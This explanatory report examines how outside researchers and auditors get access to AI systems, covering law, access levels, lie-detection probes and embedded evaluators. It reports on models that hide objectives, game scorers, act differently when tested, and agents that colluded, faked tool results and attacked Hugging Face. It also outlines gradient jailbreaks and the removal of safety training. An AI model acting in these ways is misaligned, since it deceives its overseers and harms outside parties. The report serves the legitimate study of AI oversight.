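Large samples usually require automation, which the companies' contracts often forbid. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms bar bots and scripts unless the user has an API key or permission. Researchers who paste prompts by hand avoid that restriction, and donors who use the built-in export are using a feature the company provides. Creating accounts for invented users is riskier, since it may also break rules that require accurate account details.

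Breaking a contract is not automatically a crime. The main American law on computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have been given. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites with fictitious accounts, a federal court concluded that violating a site's terms does not by itself break this law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that it doesn't cover people who misuse information they are allowed to access. The Court left open whether a limit on access could count under the law if it appears only in a contract. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not cover a test for dialect bias, and it doesn't prevent a company from suing.

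Researchers are more likely to lose their accounts than to be prosecuted. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to send them the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce film stills. A ban can end a long study early, and researchers who fear one may avoid the topics most likely to trigger it.

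The companies have reasons for these restrictions. A researcher who tests whether an assistant will help make a weapon sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon, and attackers could claim to be researchers. Automated traffic uses computing power, and a competitor can train its own model on answers collected in bulk. Chats may contain information about people who never agreed to share it. Publishing a way around the safeguards before the company has fixed the flaw can help attackers. These concerns justify close control of some tests, but they are a poor reason to ban someone who asks a shopping assistant about jackets at a modest pace.

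### Safe harbours and flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. The company would not sue them (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the research (the technical safe harbour). To tell researchers from attackers, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants and offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Researchers would be free to choose their own questions, unlike in access programmes where the company selects who takes part.

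A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor or a person whose data the researcher exposed could still take legal action. Someone, preferably outside the company, would also need to define "good faith" before a dispute arises. Even with a safe harbour, researchers would still see only the prompts and replies.

Researchers who find a fault also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have long run programmes for reporting security holes, but these often exclude bias and dangerous medical advice. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected developer. The centre would help because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A useful report needs more than one bad reply. To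 reproduce the Rufus fault and check a repair, Amazon would need the exact prompts, the date, the app version and both counts (25 of 36 and 6 of 108).

### Data access under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Only services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can be designated. They must give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security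 or trade secrets.

The Act already applies to chatbots built into a designated service, such as Grok in X. The Commission opened an investigation of Grok's use there in January 2026. A stand-alone chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it, and the duties begin four months later. ChatGPT's search feature is the clearest candidate for designation. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. If it does, it might still be unclear whether the duties cover chats that don't involve search.

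Data supplied by a company also needs checking. Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite research on social media platforms showing that such data may not match what users see. For a chatbot, researchers could compare the company's records with the same conversations exported by consenting users.

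## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor with the company's permission or legal authority could see more than uninvited researchers do. How much more she needs to see depends on what she wants to find out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured this for three kinds of audit. Seeing inside the model hardly helped in one of them, but in another the auditor could do no better than guess without it.

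### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access gives an auditor a better way to find failures than guessing which inputs might cause them. With white-box access, she can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. Words can't change by small amounts, but researchers have found workable approximations for text. The resulting inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an openly released model, then trying the same text on the closed ones.

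A black-box auditor can sometimes develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. If the attack fails, though, she can't tell whether the closed model is safe or just different from the open one. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods, including handwritten attacks, are among the best available against language models. They recommend using both black-box and white-box methods because each finds failures that the other misses.

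Auditors may need to fine-tune the model because safety training can suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. Researchers have almost entirely undone such training by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. Testing with fine-tuning matters most if outsiders may later retrain the model, because the company sells fine-tuning, releases the weights or has them stolen.

Internal access may also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose the voter worries that her assistant adjusts its account of the Senate candidates to suit her politics. A black-box auditor can find examples of this, but finding none only limits how common it can be. Casper and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the model's activations. If the classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user has called herself conservative or liberal, the model probably can't tailor its answers to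 that fact. But the test will often be inconclusive, because a large model's activations are likely to encode what the user has plainly written, whether or not the model uses it to flatter her.

Documents help the auditor decide where to look. If she knows which tests the company has run, she can run different ones. If she knows that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from a narrow group, she can check for that group's biases.

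Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access. But auditors aren't the only ones who complain about limited access. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports that respondents to its consultation called lack of access one of the main barriers to accountability.

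### The companies' case against it

Companies worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets, help someone copy the model or reveal personal data in training sets and logs. These worries have some basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used log probabilities alone to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who can examine the safety filters learns how to get past them. Someone with a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests, could use it to plan a cyberattack. An auditor who works for several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Companies must also assign staff to supervise auditors, sometimes just before a release.

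Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary programming interfaces to extract training data and to train rival models on the answers. Companies accept these risks from paying customers, so what matters is how much risk an auditor under contract would add. Casper and colleagues think an auditor might add less than the company's own engineers, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Charnock and colleagues expect that safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and restricted accounts can probably control the risk. A later section covers technical methods for granting access without handing over the model.

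Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Casper and colleagues note that a deep audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose the company to lawsuits. When a company cites trade secrets, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting them or avoiding those risks. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

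### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks, which they call probes, as auditors. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times. When two combinations score equally well, an auditor can substitute one resource for another, for example by using more queries to make up for less access.

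The first task was to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the prediction for person x, A marks the group and E is the average. If a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. A gap of zero doesn't prove the model is fair, since it could still approve the wrong people in both groups.

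The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, deliberately widening the gap in some and narrowing it in others. The probe estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. With a moderately large probe, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access probably helped less because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

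An auditor can estimate the gap in approval rates between two groups by counting approvals. With 50 queries per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10. With 5,000 queries per group, it falls to 0.01. Someone testing a shopping assistant for dialect bias should therefore ask for a higher query limit before asking for the model's weights.

### Detecting a false response

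In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query and returned the model's response to another. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. For each false response, they chose a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. In a trial without this matching, the model's raw score revealed the deception almost every time.

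They measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for detecting changed models. Here it is the probability that the probe gives a random false response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

A probe given only the model's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" and a "no" are equally believable from an unfamiliar model. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still held details of the input that later layers had discarded. These averages include tests with very few queries, and results improved with more queries up to about 100.

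The simulated developer carelessly passed on the genuine internal values for the wrong input. A more determined developer could forge those values too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer, but say an auditor facing such a forgery would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples.

Unlike the probe, an outside auditor can also send the same queries from an ordinary customer's account and compare the two sets of answers with the statistical tests used to detect model substitution. This requires no internal access, but it works only if the company doesn't recognise the account.

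### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models with public weights: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Their replies came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. A user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

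With 3,000 example replies and no internal layers, the average AUROC was 0.86 from the text alone and 0.90 with a summary of the log probabilities added. With only the internal layer nearest the output, it was 0.92 for 100 replies and 0.98 for 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the mean results for the largest probe.

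| Model | 3,000 replies, no internal layers | 100 replies, one layer | 3,000 replies, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Mistral and Gemma, auditors with 3,000 replies and no access to internal layers did at least as well as those with 100 replies and access to one layer. Most of the average advantage of internal access came from Qwen. A rule that set the level of access based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little for another.

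The auditor's computing power mattered little. With 3,000 replies, a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC by at most 0.035, and the much simpler logistic regression did about as well as the neural network. Running all four models over the main set of replies took only 2.4 hours of graphics-chip time. Auditors are likely to find it harder to get permission for this kind of audit than to get the hardware.

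### Lies the detector hasn't seen before

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three other kinds of lies. In the first, the user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing an answer it knows. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it normally claims. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on the new kinds. For the multiple-choice lies, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

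More training data often failed to help. When the auditor had access to internal layers, going from 100 to 3,000 training replies lowered the probe's average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, though the score rose in four of the 11 combinations of model and lie. The probe may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive instead of deception itself. Llama's results fit this explanation, because its score fell least on lies about its own character, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

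A detector with a high AUROC can still make many false accusations when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, among 100,000 replies it will catch 90 lies and flag 4,995 honest replies. Fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be lies. The detector could still help an auditor choose which replies to read, but it couldn't establish that a particular reply was dishonest.

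The evidence that one resource can substitute for another is also limited. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and invented data, and the third used four open models on benchmark questions, whereas commercial assistants have tools, memory and much longer conversations. The study's trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs, selected on the test data, which makes every combination look better than it typically was. With a small probe and only the text, for example, the average score for Mistral was 0.777 and the best was 0.806. The lie-detection scores given above are averages. A better-designed probe, however, might achieve more with the same access.

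The researchers also trained their probes on cases where they knew the right answer. An auditor rarely has thousands of confirmed lies from the model she is examining, so she may have to train her detector on another model or on staged lies. The detector would then lose accuracy, as the researchers' probes did on new kinds of lies.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding a fault is harder when the auditor hasn't been told what to look for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues set this problem for several teams. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. The organisers trained a language model to exploit known errors in such scores and not to reveal that it was doing so. The auditing teams didn't know this objective, but they could test the model's behaviour,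 study its internals and search its training data.

Several teams identified the model's concealed objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that success relied heavily on samples of that data. However, Goyal and colleagues describe the failed team as limited to API access, while the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. One failure also doesn't prove that a black-box search must fail. Still, the results suggest that an auditor looking for a concealed objective should ask about the training data as well as the weights.

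The organisers could check the answers because they had planted the objective. In a real audit, a team that found nothing wouldn't know whether there was nothing to find or they had missed something.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors with different levels of access can reach similar-sounding conclusions, so readers need to know how far to trust each conclusion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

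| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, log-probability data, filters she can switch off, some documents | Standard tests of this system found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
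| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, some training data, staff interviews | She reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules | Problems in areas she didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, all training data, full records of computing use | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
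| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. AAL-4 resembles arms treaty verification, and they think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought that, with prompt investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year.

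Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, and the levels draw on practice in other industries rather than on experiments comparing audits. The levels are useful mainly because they make the auditor state what she took on trust. "No dangerous ability found" is much weaker evidence at AAL-1, where she largely accepts the company's account, than at AAL-3.

The labels can still be confusing. Brundage and colleagues describe the queries at AAL-1 as black-box, but Casper and colleagues would count this as grey-box access because the auditor also receives the scores used to calculate log probabilities.

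Charnock and colleagues proposed three similarly named Access Levels in the same month. These levels describe what the auditor receives rather than how confident she can be. They are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to release depends on the result.

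They also treat time as a separate part of access. Deep access is of little use to an auditor who doesn't have time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Matching access to the question

In both sets of levels, several kinds of access increase together. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor may do better to negotiate for the specific resource her question requires. For example, a fairness audit needs many queries but perhaps no internal access, while an investigation of the company's decisions needs documents and interviews.

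The table gives the least access likely to produce a useful answer. The entries on false responses, lies and hidden objectives each rest mainly on a single experiment.

| Audit question | Least access | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant serve one group worse than another? | Black-box, with many matched queries | Test prompts that differ from real users' requests |
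| Has the service changed since last month? | Black-box, with earlier answers to compare | A harmless software or hardware update |
| Did a refusal come from the model or a filter? | Black-box, with filters she can switch off | Refusals that depend on the system prompt |
| Does the model have a known kind of dangerous ability? | Black-box, with filters switched off | Abilities that take more skill or time to bring out |
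| Did the company return the model's real response? | Raw scores and internal layers, or a disguised customer account | Forged internal values; a recognised account |
| Is a reply likely to be a lie? | Log probabilities; preferably one internal layer | New kinds of lies; false alarms |
| Could retraining restore a suppressed ability? | Permission to fine-tune | Too little fine-tuning, or the wrong kind |
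| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Probably samples of training data, perhaps also the weights | An objective that leaves few traces in the samples |
| Is the audited model the one the public uses? | Grey-box, with deployment records and repeated checks | A change after the last check |
| Did the company follow its own safety rules? | Internal documents and staff interviews | Concealment in areas she didn't sample |
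| Has the company trained a model in secret? | Full records of computing use; hardware checks if it might falsify them | Computing power missing from the records |

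## What happens when companies let outside evaluators in?

Companies have admitted outside evaluators in several ways, from a few days of testing before a release to a permanent desk in the office.

### Tests around a release

The most familiar arrangement is a test shortly before a new model goes on sale. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an evaluator says companies often give only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the short timeline. Without that disclosure, a reader could easily mistake a brief check for a thorough one, because the reports companies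 publish with new models often include little about how the tests worked.

Evaluators can learn more if the company also answers questions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence in the results. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it often cheated. METR could not independently confirm every answer on the checklist, so the checklist helps only if the company answers honestly.

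Government institutes don't depend on fees from AI companies, but they may still need the companies' consent to test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models by agreement with developers. It suggests testing a model at several points, including when it surpasses earlier models during training and when the company adds a feature such as web search. A test before release could miss a fault that appears only after a voter's assistant gains access to the news.

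Models may also behave differently when they recognise an evaluator. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because a model that can tell it is being tested might hide bad behaviour.

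### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when many of them began cooperating without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI.

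| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises; the plan was two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after the first data proved too limited |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning |
| Model access | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity; no queries to the unreleased model mainly responsible |
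| Publication | Their own report, which OpenAI could redact |
| Money | No payment; OpenAI covered computing worth about $400,000 at its usual prices |

From the transcripts, the investigators learned much that no outsider with an ordinary account could have found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 joined the attack. The investigators could also study the agents' motives by reading their reasoning. The most common reason agents gave was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

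In a summary of the investigation published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the set, contained tool results that an agent had deliberately faked. The fakes the investigators saw were simple trials and easy to notice. The investigators found no sign that agents had altered the original record behind the transcripts, but that finding covers only the week they studied. Auditors should therefore ask whether the system they are examining could write to the logs they receive.

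Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered a manual analysis in that time "completely infeasible". They noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected one. Its analysis also relied too heavily on what the agents wrote. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the model "very credulous". In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analysis by an unrelated model could have caught some of these errors, and OpenAI could have run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending the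 transcripts to a competitor.

Without access to the main model, the investigators couldn't recreate a situation, change one detail and see whether the agents still attacked. Their account of the agents' motives therefore depends on what the agents wrote at the time. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers after the incident, so it wasn't singling out METR.

OpenAI describes the investigation as independent. The researchers reached their own conclusions, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. But OpenAI set the terms, which limited what the researchers could conclude. The terms excluded OpenAI's agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, the continued compromise of its own systems after 13 July, the quality of its safeguards, and its plans to improve them. The report therefore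 gives strong evidence about one week of agent behaviour, but almost none about whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

OpenAI published its own 38-page account on the same day, covering the full two months in less depth. Greenblatt writes that the investigators hadn't seen it beforehand and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so METR's involvement shouldn't be taken as confirmation of it. The investigators still praised the arrangement as a precedent. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and allowed unusually heavy use of its models for the analysis. METR would like such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

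### A desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement. In an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models, he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outsiders similar access.

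Part of the case for embedded evaluators is that they can pursue new questions as they come up. METR's team had to go back to OpenAI twice for more data, whereas an embedded evaluator could ask for it the same day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that people matter more than files. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

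Apollo Research also argues that a company may have good evidence that its model is safe but be unable to publish it without revealing how it trains models. An outsider could inspect the evidence and report only the conclusion. By examining several companies, the same outsider could also build expertise in problems that any single company rarely sees, such as a model that secretly works against its developer. Apollo concedes that this works only if such reviews become normal practice.

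The opposing worry is that evaluators who share an office with employees will come to think like them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Nobody has measured this effect in an AI company. Replacing evaluators after a fixed term would weaken the friendships, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

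Disputes may arise more often over publication than over office friendships. Amodei says that Anthropic could redact material that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The effect of this rule depends largely on who decides whether a passage fits one of those categories. For example, if an evaluator finds that the company shortened a safety test to meet a release date, both the test and the date might be proprietary. A third party could settle such disputes, or the report could at least include a note wherever the company had removed something, with the reason.

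Anthropic gave the first embedded contract to the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. The agreement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators within weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

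### OpenAI's dismissals

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he writes that the company told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations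 and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, who is sympathetic to the researchers, quotes OpenAI as saying that its own investigation confirmed the breach. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

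The public statements don't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described the alleged breach in enough detail to check. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee who helps an investigation may break a confidentiality rule if nobody has told her exactly what she may share. Companies could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing with evaluators beforehand on a written list of topics and records that staff may discuss. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who heard Korbak's account have cause to be more guarded in their next interview with an evaluator.

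The law gives such employees only limited protection. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. It does not include outside evaluators among those recipients.

### Who pays, and who can do the work

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the day Anthropic announced its contract. The letter sets minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The table compares Accenture and METR on these and related points.

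| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Anthropic pays directly for now | Takes no payment from AI companies |
| Other dealings | Helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses | Uses AI companies' products without paying the full computing cost; gains access to unreleased models |
| Personal ties | Not addressed in the companies' press releases | Works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff; some evaluators have close relationships with such staff |

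Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, because it earns money when businesses adopt Anthropic's products, and a damaging report could make those products harder to sell. The caps that auditors in other industries use on a single client's share of fees would not prevent this conflict. With annual revenue of around $70 billion, Accenture would easily meet those caps and could lose Anthropic's evaluation work without much harm.

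METR avoids taking payment from the companies, but it still needs their goodwill. It has disclosed that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic is discussing a role for METR in embedded evaluation, which METR would fund itself. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding should come from governments or from a pool. A pool would stop an evaluator's pay from depending on the company it evaluates, provided that someone other than the contributors assigned evaluators to companies.

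At present, companies generally set the terms of outside evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator who refuses a four-day test may lose the work to one who accepts it.

A shortage of qualified people makes this harder to change. The head of Fathom told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR had to bring in an investigator from Redwood to make up a team of three. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't examine work that none of its members understands. People with these skills have often worked at AI companies or have friends there, so a strict ban on personal ties would exclude many of the best candidates. It would be more practical to disclose the ties and keep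 anyone who has them out of the final judgement.

Companies also have reasons to be selective about whom they admit. A small non-profit with powerful access can be an easier target for attackers than the company it examines. METR (2026) reports that in May, attackers repeatedly probed its systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed part of a database through its public website.

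Almost everyone who recommends more audits has something to gain from them. METR and Apollo would get more access, and consultancies more contracts. Fathom has campaigned for laws that would create independent verification bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. That's true, but this position also serves the developers' interests by leaving them in charge. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer proposals that specify what an auditor must do over general calls for more auditing.

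### What the law requires

Kokotajlo argues that only a legal mandate would shift the balance of power. Shortly after the White House published its accord on 29 September, NPR reported that no law yet required companies to submit to outside evaluation. Illinois may be an exception, since its SB 315 concerns independent audits of the largest AI developers. NPR's statement would still be correct if the audit requirement takes effect later than the law itself.

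California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside assessors were involved, though a company can comply by reporting that it used none. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack might not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer can count without injuring anyone if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behaviour met that test.

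New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

Two other Californian bills address the auditors themselves. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving certified developers a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage that their AI had caused. Companies would have had a reason to volunteer for checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as considered in 2025, would have made auditors register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

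The European Commission has the strongest right of access. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that run assistants such as ChatGPT. If a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company doesn't choose the evaluator or the questions. The Commission can demand access through the programming interface or by other means, including the source code, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act doesn't oblige companies to hire outside evaluators routinely, and the Commission may not have enough experts to use its powers often.

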